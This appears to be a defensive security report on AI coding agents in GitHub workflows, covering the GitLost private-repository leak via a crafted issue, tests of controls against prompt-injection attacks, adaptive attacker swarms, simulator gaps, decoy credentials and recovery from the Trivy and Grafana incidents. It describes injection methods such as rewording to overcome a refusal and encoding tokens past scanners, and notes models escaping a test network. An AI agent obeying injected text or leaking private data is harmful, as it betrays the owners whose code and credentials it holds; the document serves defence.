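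GitHub's log scan starts only after a run has finished, and by then anyone watching a public log could have copied the key. It looks for providers' token formats and does not detect generic passwords or customer-defined formats. It sends no notifications during the preview, so someone has to check the list of alerts. Only enterprise customers with a security licence can use it, and it is off by default. It could still help with long-lived keys, because GitHub tests whether some types still work and keeps the alert after the log is deleted.

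Encoding hides a token from such a scan, as it did in Guan's attack on Copilot, unless the scanner also looks for encoded forms. Base64, for example, converts data three bytes at a time, so a token's fixed beginning has three possible encoded forms, depending on its position in the text. A scanner can search for all three, but an attacker can then encode the token twice or split it between two comments, so the defender needs another rule.

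Blocking every long string of random-looking characters would catch more credentials, but it would also block commit identifiers and package checksums, which are common in software projects. Private source code and documents usually contain no fixed pattern that a filter could search for.

### GitLost

The security company Noma Security leaked an ordinary document of this kind in a demonstration it published in July 2026. Levi's *GitLost* describes a GitHub Agentic Workflows setup in which assigning an issue triggered an agent that read the issue's title and body and replied with a public comment. The agent could also read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones.

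The test issue looked like a sales executive's routine meeting notes. It included a request for the contents of the README files in a public repository and a private one. The agent fetched both and posted them publicly. Levi had tried several versions of the issue and found that adding one linking word led the model to answer when it would otherwise have refused.

The leaked file was a short test document in the researchers' own account, so no real organisation is known to have lost data. *GitLost*, from mcp.directory, reconstructs the configuration from the public test repository, so the layers can be examined one by one.

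| Layer | Configuration in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Credential isolation | The gateway held the GitHub token | The token stayed hidden, but the agent could request files with it |
| Token permissions | Read-only, but covering a private repository | The private file was within reach |
| Repository filter | Present, with values filled in at run time | It evidently allowed the private repository |
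| Network firewall | On | It had no effect, because the file left in a GitHub comment |
| Permitted writes | One comment, with no restriction on content | The comment was allowed |
| Threat detection | On | It did not block the comment |
| Human approval | None | Nobody read the comment before it appeared |

The token was misconfigured. The workflow file requested read access only to its own repository. According to GitHub's FAQ, a workflow needs a personal access token created for that purpose to read other repositories, and the researchers had supplied one. A token limited to the public repository would have stopped the leak, no matter how persuasive the issue was. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that a repository filter can narrow what a token allows but never widen it, so a filter set to the public repository would also have stopped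 the leak.

The system checked separately whether the agent could read the file and whether it could post a comment, but not whether it could post the file's contents in a public comment. The gateway already logs the agent's tool calls, so it could block public comments from a run once the agent has read anything private. This check would not need to recognise the secret, so encoding the text would not get around it. However, it would also block harmless comments by an agent that had read one private file for background.

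GitHub had announced something similar in *Under the hood* before Noma published its findings, promising controls across tool servers that would depend on whether a repository was public or private. The project's open-source code later gained a setting for flows from private to public repositories, and a workflow that permits all such flows will not compile in strict mode.

Noma told GitHub about GitLost before publishing its findings and, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), published them with GitHub's knowledge. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that GitHub did not answer questions from The Register and had not added a warning that Noma proposed for the documentation. As of July, GitLost had no code fix or CVE number.

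Several developers objected that this was not a vulnerability in GitHub. In comments that mcp.directory collected, they pointed out that the researchers had created a broad token, given it to an agent that answered strangers, and ignored documentation that recommends the narrowest access possible. They are right about the cause. But the researchers had to set up the conditions they were testing, and some real teams have probably also used one token for a whole organisation because it is convenient. GitHub also advertises its six layers as preventing agents from leaking private data, and a team that believed this might well be less careful with the token.

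In *GitLost flaw lets attackers trick GitHub AI agent into leaking private repos*, Levi attributes the leak to a mismatch between the agent's permissions and the sources of its inputs. Maintainers can check for the same mismatch by listing which workflows start on public events and which repositories their tokens can read. An alert when an agent reads a repository other than its own would also have detected the leak, though possibly only after the comment had appeared.

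### Limits on who may start the agent

GitHub's *Security Best Practices* notes that agentic workflows triggered by pull requests ignore those from forks unless the maintainer allows them. For organisations, the roadmap's rules on who can start workflows can name individual users, roles such as administrator, or specific automated accounts. The rules can also run in a trial mode that reports which runs they would have blocked.

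*GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, 2026) describes the main change as separating permission to write code from permission to run workflows. This helps against stolen tokens as well as strangers. Suppose a thief has a token from an ordinary contributor who can change the date library's code. If only two release managers may start the publishing workflow, the thief can alter a file but can't start the release. The rule fails if the token belongs to a release manager, or if a release manager starts the workflow without noticing the altered file.

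Requiring approval for newcomers is a weaker restriction. Houwing writes that since 2021 GitHub has required someone to approve workflow runs from first-time contributors. An attacker can get past the default setting by first contributing a real spelling fix. The requirement covers pull requests but not issues, and issues were the more common source of outsiders' text in vulnerable agent workflows.

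All these rules check who started the run, but someone else may have written the text the agent reads. In GitLost and in Guan's attack on Copilot, the run began when somebody assigned an issue written by an outsider. Maintainers assign issues routinely and have no reason to think of it as running an outsider's instructions. A workflow that relies on these checks should therefore also check who wrote the text.

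These restrictions mostly burden public projects, which can't exclude strangers from bug triage. As a compromise, they can let anyone start an agent that can only choose labels, but require a maintainer's command to start one that can read private code or write free text.

### What an approver actually approves

A person who reads a proposed comment can catch things that a scanner can't. In GitLost, an employee who recognised the private file would have stopped the leak. But review delays comments and takes someone's attention. If an agent drafts forty comments a day and each takes a minute to check, review adds forty minutes of manual work a day to a task that was meant to be automated. Reviewing only the risky outputs, such as those from runs that read private data, would take less time.

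The approval page should show reviewers the exact output, including hidden comments and invisible characters, because a manipulated agent can write a reassuring summary of its own proposal. Houwing notes that GitHub workflows could originally approve pull requests, which satisfied rules requiring approval even if no person had approved the change. GitHub added a setting to prevent this in 2022 but still allowed workflow approvals by default, so maintainers of older projects should check it.

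A reviewer can read an entire workflow file and still miss what the job will do, because the job may depend on other files. For example, a short workflow might start a deployment tool that reads a folder of configuration files. When a reviewer approves the workflow, the system records a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if the workflow file changes. If someone later edits a configuration file to give the deployed program access to stored data, the workflow's digest still matches, so the deployment goes ahead with permissions the reviewer never saw.

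Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, measured how often this gap occurs in ordinary development, using 5,251 commits from 20 public repositories. Of these commits, 542 changed a file that the approved job reads, and 296 of the 542 (54.6%) left the approved file untouched. The share ranged from 1 of 24 in projects that generate their workflow files to 145 of 184 where separate files determine what a release installs. None of these changes was an attack. Hossen chose repositories whose jobs rely on other files, so the figure doesn't represent GitHub as a whole, but it shows that a check on one file can miss many relevant changes. In one demonstration, a one-line edit removed the human approval that a project required for high-risk changes, and the edit passed the check on the approved file.

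For a single release, the simplest remedy is to approve an exact commit and run only that commit, because a commit specifies the exact contents of every file in the repository. This doesn't work for standing approvals, such as a rule that lets an agent run its test command for weeks without asking, because any edit to the repository would cancel them. For these, Hossen proposes recording a digest of exactly the files the job reads.

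That requires a correct list of files, and agents are not quite reliable enough to provide it. Codex and Claude Code included every necessary file in 59 of 62 runs. In two of the other three runs, the agent's record covered a cloud deployment but left out all the files that defined it, and nothing in the record revealed the omission. Hossen recommends taking the list from the deployment tool or a file the project maintains, and treating the agent's list only as a suggestion.

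The fuller check also requires approval more often. Across the 20 repositories, the approved file changed in 246 commits, while at least one file the job reads changed in 542. Reviewers would get about 2.2 times as many requests, roughly one for every ten commits, so they might read each one less carefully.

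## How well the controls work, and recovery when they fail

Isbarov and colleagues ran the most direct test of these controls on real build machines. They used GitInject, their program for attacking live workflows, to run nine attacks against various controls. Four attacks tried to steal a credential, four tried to make the agent overlook a flaw in the code, and one only ran up the owner's model bill. The researchers also ran five ordinary review tasks, such as spotting a vulnerability or a gap in the tests, to see how much useful work each control prevented.

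| Control | Attacks that still succeeded (of 9) | Stole a secret | Corrupted a review | Wasted money | Useful tasks preserved (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Credentials not saved at checkout | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Tool restriction | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Instruction files removed | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Those three together | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Those three and an author filter | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
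| Author filter alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| No permission to merge | 9 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The number of attacks that still work under each control is a poor guide for a team that mainly fears theft. Restricting tools left five attacks working, more than removing the instruction files did, but none of the five stole anything. With the instruction files removed, an attacker could still steal the repository token through the pull request's text.

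Turning off the checkout setting that saves the token is the obvious first step, because it stopped three of the four thefts without preventing any useful work. The fourth theft took Google's model key from the harness's process, which the setting doesn't affect. Restricting tools stopped that theft too, by denying the agent the shell commands it needed. It could not protect the reviews, because an agent can leave out a warning without using the shell.

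When the researchers restricted the agent's tools, the one review task that needed a shell failed. One task also failed when they removed the instruction files by deleting every Markdown file from the checkout. It was probably the same task, because four of the five tasks still worked when the researchers combined the two controls. With only five tasks, this is a rough measure of lost usefulness.

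### What the zeros mean

The author filter stopped all nine attacks because each came in a pull request from someone outside the trusted list, and the filter keeps the agent from running on those. A project that wants automated review of strangers' code would not get it from this setup. The filter also does not protect against a malicious instruction file merged before the filter was in place.

The researchers did not test the controls against their two attacks through issues, because the controls apply to pull requests. This is a large omission, since most of the vulnerable workflows that Wang and colleagues found took in issue text written by outsiders. Each case also had only five runs, so the uncertainty is as wide as in the team's other experiments.

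The attacks also stayed the same when the controls changed. An attacker who found the shell blocked might try another tool, or have the agent write a malicious file for a later step to run. Isbarov and colleagues acknowledge that blocking the commands they tested does not stop every way of getting a credential.

### Attackers who adapt

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested models against an attacker that learns from its failures. The attacker consisted of sixteen AI agents in eight teams, which shared notes and compared their best attempts, with up to 320 attempts per scenario. In each of 100 scenarios, the target model was doing an ordinary task when a tool returned text that contained the attack. The attack succeeded if the model then made a particular unrelated tool call, such as recording someone's blood pressure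 while booking a tutoring session. The calls were harmless, so a model could not resist the attack just by recognising a dangerous request.

The most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, held out in 66% of the scenarios, while the other six models held out in 1% to 10%. Within the first 150 attempts, three older Gemini models failed to beat Gemini 4 Argon in any scenario, but Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13 when attacking itself. A model that has resisted every attack so far can therefore start to fail when a better attacker becomes available.

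These rates don't transfer directly to build machines. The researchers switched off the protections that Google runs outside the model, and their scenarios used simulated tools. An attacker who filed 320 strange issues on a public repository would also attract attention.

However, the attacker could practise in private. A public repository's workflow file usually contains the agent's prompt, and GitInject can reconstruct the prompt from that file and try attacks on the model directly. Each attempt takes under five seconds, and the maintainer would see only the final version. Some real attackers do seem to prepare, since about one in five of the hidden attacks that Nakibly and Babo collected from GitHub named the target agent's actual tools or output fields.

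*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) reviews 78 studies and reports that adaptive attacks succeed more than 85% of the time against state-of-the-art defences.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations against an adaptive attacker. Every defence that relied on the model eventually broke, but a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user received it, let nothing leak in 15,000 attacks. This supports checking an agent's output in a separate job, although the filter only had to guard responses to a user, and an agent on a build machine can have many outbound channels. Guan's encoded token also got past GitHub's scanner.

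### The missing test of network limits

There is little comparable evidence for egress control. A July 2026 review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, found only one paper in that category. The paper's system filtered messages between agents and limited the detail in what they sent out, which substantially reduced successful attacks. However, the attacks were simulated, and the setting was quite different from a build machine with an allowlist.

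Past failures show that the software that enforces the rules matters as much as the rules themselves. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped their test network because the package proxy, the program through which they installed software, was vulnerable. It recommends that outside evaluators check whether an agent can obtain credentials or data that its task doesn't require.

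There is better evidence on how much such limits reduce agents' performance. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks at three levels of restriction. The strictest level allowed connections only to 205 domains used by developers and to the model's provider, made most of the disk read-only and removed administrator rights. Seven tasks became impossible. On the other 82, the agents' success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

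Most of that loss came from running without administrator rights, which alone reduced the success rate to 66.9%. The allowlist and the other restrictions together lowered it by only another 1.8 percentage points. The agents became more expensive to run because they often responded to a blocked download by building the missing tool from source. On two tasks that the researchers ran 100 times under each condition, the median cost roughly tripled. The study did not measure how many attacks the restrictions would stop.

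### Why simulated tests miss real attacks

Most tests of prompt injection use simulated tools, partly because setting up a live repository for each attempt takes a minute or two. The table gives the full results of Isbarov and colleagues' comparison, in which 14 attack routes had worked on real machines and 55 had failed.

| Simulator | Working attacks it missed | Failed attacks it predicted would work | Agreement with live results |
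|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 71.4% (10 of 14) | 14.5% (8 of 55) | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 100% (14 of 14) | 0% | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 100% (14 of 14) | 0% | 79.7% |

The misses happened because the simulators lacked the files and settings of a real build machine. Suppose a manipulated agent follows an instruction to read the project's git settings. On a real machine, the checkout action may have saved the repository token there, so the command can return a working credential. The simulated shell has no such file and returns nothing, so the simulator counts the attack as a failure even though the model followed the attacker's instruction.

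AgentDojo predicted that some attacks would work when a real machine would have stopped them. These false alarms occurred because AgentDojo did not reproduce the sandbox that removes secrets from the shell's environment or the network rules that block uploads.

The agreement figures are misleading because most of the attacks failed. A program that always predicted failure would agree with the live results in 55 of 69 cases, or 79.7%. InjecAgent and ToolEmu got that score because they detected none of the 14 attacks that succeeded.

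A simulator without a saved token also can't test the setting that stops the checkout action from saving one, because the result is the same whether the setting is on or off. These three simulators weren't designed for this purpose, and Isbarov and colleagues expect adding the machine's files and settings to narrow the gap. AgentDojo's miss rate is based on only 14 working attacks, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 88%.

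### What records can show

A job that finishes normally may still have leaked its secrets. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) describes the March 2026 attack on the company's Trivy scanner, in which an altered action stole credentials before running the real scan, so users saw the output they expected.

A record of network connections would have helped in that case, because the malware sent the data to an unfamiliar domain. But the domain was a misspelling of Aqua Security's name, so someone skimming the record could easily have missed it. If the upload failed and the malware had a suitable token, it created a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and put the data there. The record would then show only traffic to GitHub.

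Blocked connections are weak evidence of theft. Under the strictest policy that Davidovich and colleagues tested, agents tried to reach a blocked address in 500 of 2,051 runs, even though nobody was attacking them. Those 500 runs averaged 10.5 attempts each. A team that raised an alarm at every blocked connection would soon ignore the alarms.

A record of a manipulated agent's tool calls can show that the agent opened a credential file and then posted a long comment, which a connection record can't show. But malware running outside the harness makes no tool calls, so the record would miss it, and malware inside the harness could falsify the record. A gateway outside the agent's container can keep a more trustworthy record of the calls that pass through it.

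The service that accepts a credential can record the address it was used from. If a publishing token is normally used from one self-hosted machine with a fixed address, its use from anywhere else is a strong warning. The signal is weaker for hosted machines, because their addresses change and a thief can rent them too. Checking the address also fails if malware uses the token during the job, because the request then comes from the usual machine.

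### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, also called a canary token or honeytoken, looks like a real key but gives no useful access and alerts the owner when someone tries to use it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use the decoy, so an alert is good evidence that someone has taken it.

Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, had planted thousands of decoy credentials across its code and systems. According to its *Grafana security update* (2025), one triggered an alert on April 26, 2025, and the investigation led to a recently enabled GitHub workflow that had exposed several tokens. Wiz's *Grafana GitHub Action attempted supply chain attack* reports that the attacker had copied the workflow's environment variables, encrypted them and deleted the repository copy used in the attack. The decoy exposed the theft despite this cleanup but did not prevent it. The attacker used stolen credentials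 to enter four private repositories, though Grafana Labs found no changes to its code.

*Detecting CI/CD supply chain attacks with canary credentials* describes a test by Tracebit, which sells decoys. Tracebit placed a decoy cloud key in a job on a hosted machine and ran the malicious Trivy code, which took the key from the runner's memory. Using the stolen key triggered an alert that identified the affected workflow. Such an alert can tell a team where to start, but it comes only when the thief uses the key.

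*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives a formula for the chance of an alert. If a thief finds *m* real credentials and *k* decoys and tries one at random, the chance is:

P(alert) = *k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*)

Here *β* is the chance that the alarm misses the use of a decoy. With four real keys, one decoy and a perfect alarm, the chance of detecting a thief who tries one key at random is 20%. Adding three more decoys raises it to 50%. A thief who tests every key will trigger a perfect alarm even if there is only one decoy.

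The chance that a decoy key reveals a theft can fall to almost zero if the thief can tell which keys are real. On a public repository, the workflow file often names the secret that the publishing step uses, so a thief who reads it can ignore the other keys. Decoys also cannot detect the theft of source code or the misuse of a real key through a proxy. A lack of alerts from decoys is therefore poor evidence that nothing was stolen.

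An early warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. According to the AI Incident Database, StepSecurity's monitoring system flagged the unauthorised Cline release at 11:40 UTC on February 17, 2026, 14 minutes after it was published, but Cline took almost eight hours to replace the release.

### Stop the jobs, then revoke everything

Recovery starts with stopping every job the attacker might influence. The team should cancel running jobs and disable the workflow on all branches, since an old branch may hold a vulnerable copy. Cancelling a job also invalidates its repository token. The team should disconnect self-hosted machines from the network, because malware may remain on disk after the job stops. It will need the logs later, so it should save a private copy before deleting any public ones.

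The team should revoke the old credentials before creating new ones. If it stores a new key while the thief still has a token that can read it, the thief can steal the new key too.

After an attacker stole a Trivy service account's token in February, the maintainers replaced their credentials on March 1, but Aqua Security later found that some old ones still worked. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) adds that the replacement took a few days, during which the attacker could have used a valid token to steal the new secrets. On March 19 the attacker published a malicious version of Trivy and altered 76 of the 77 version tags of its GitHub action. The maintainers removed the malicious files within about three hours, but on March 22 the attacker got back in, published more malicious files and made internal repositories public.

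Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* advises revoking all credentials at the same time before issuing replacements. This stops releases and deployments until the new credentials are in place, but a short outage is usually better than replacing credentials one by one if an attacker may still have access.

The team must also confirm that each revocation worked, for example by checking that a harmless request with the old token fails. Cline had relied on a management page that did not list its exposed npm token, and it now tests old credentials directly.

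A wrong guess about which jobs the attacker reached can do just as much damage. Grafana Labs detected malicious activity on May 11, 2026, after an attack through packages from the TanStack project. It quickly replaced many of its workflow tokens but missed one, which the attackers used to enter the company's GitHub repositories. A later review found that the attackers had compromised a workflow that Grafana Labs had judged unaffected. The company received a ransom demand on May 16 and decided not to pay. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the damage stayed within its GitHub environment. A team should revoke every credential a suspicious job could have reached, even without evidence of theft.

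### Trace the damage and check the releases

The team then has to work out what the thief could have done with each credential while it was valid. The thief might have used a repository token to change a workflow, and that workflow might have had a publishing token or a cloud role. The team has to follow each of these links and look for new users, keys and login rules, because the wfx-loot attacker created access that survived the replacement of every stolen token. After the Trivy attack, Aqua Security told users to replace every secret available to an affected job and to search developers' computers for a program that the malware installed to download more code.

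Published packages need checking even if the theft seems to have been brief. Cline examined every release from December 21, 2025, when it added the vulnerable workflow, to February 17, 2026. It matched each version of its editor extensions to a repository tag and an authorised workflow run. It also downloaded each npm package and compared the files with the source code of the matching commit.

Comparing the files is a stronger check than matching the version to a legitimate run, because a poisoned cache can put malware into a package that an authorised workflow builds. If a package contains compiled files, the team may have to rebuild it on a clean machine before comparing them.

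The history GitHub displays can mislead an investigator too. The Trivy attacker copied the author names, dates and descriptions of the original commits, and GitHub showed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered tags. One sign of the forgery was that commits dated as early as 2021 were recorded as following one from March 2026. Aqua Security therefore advised users to pin the action to a safe commit.

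The team should delete all caches before rebuilding anything. If a poisoned entry remains, the first otherwise clean release job may restore it and leak the new publishing credential to the attacker.
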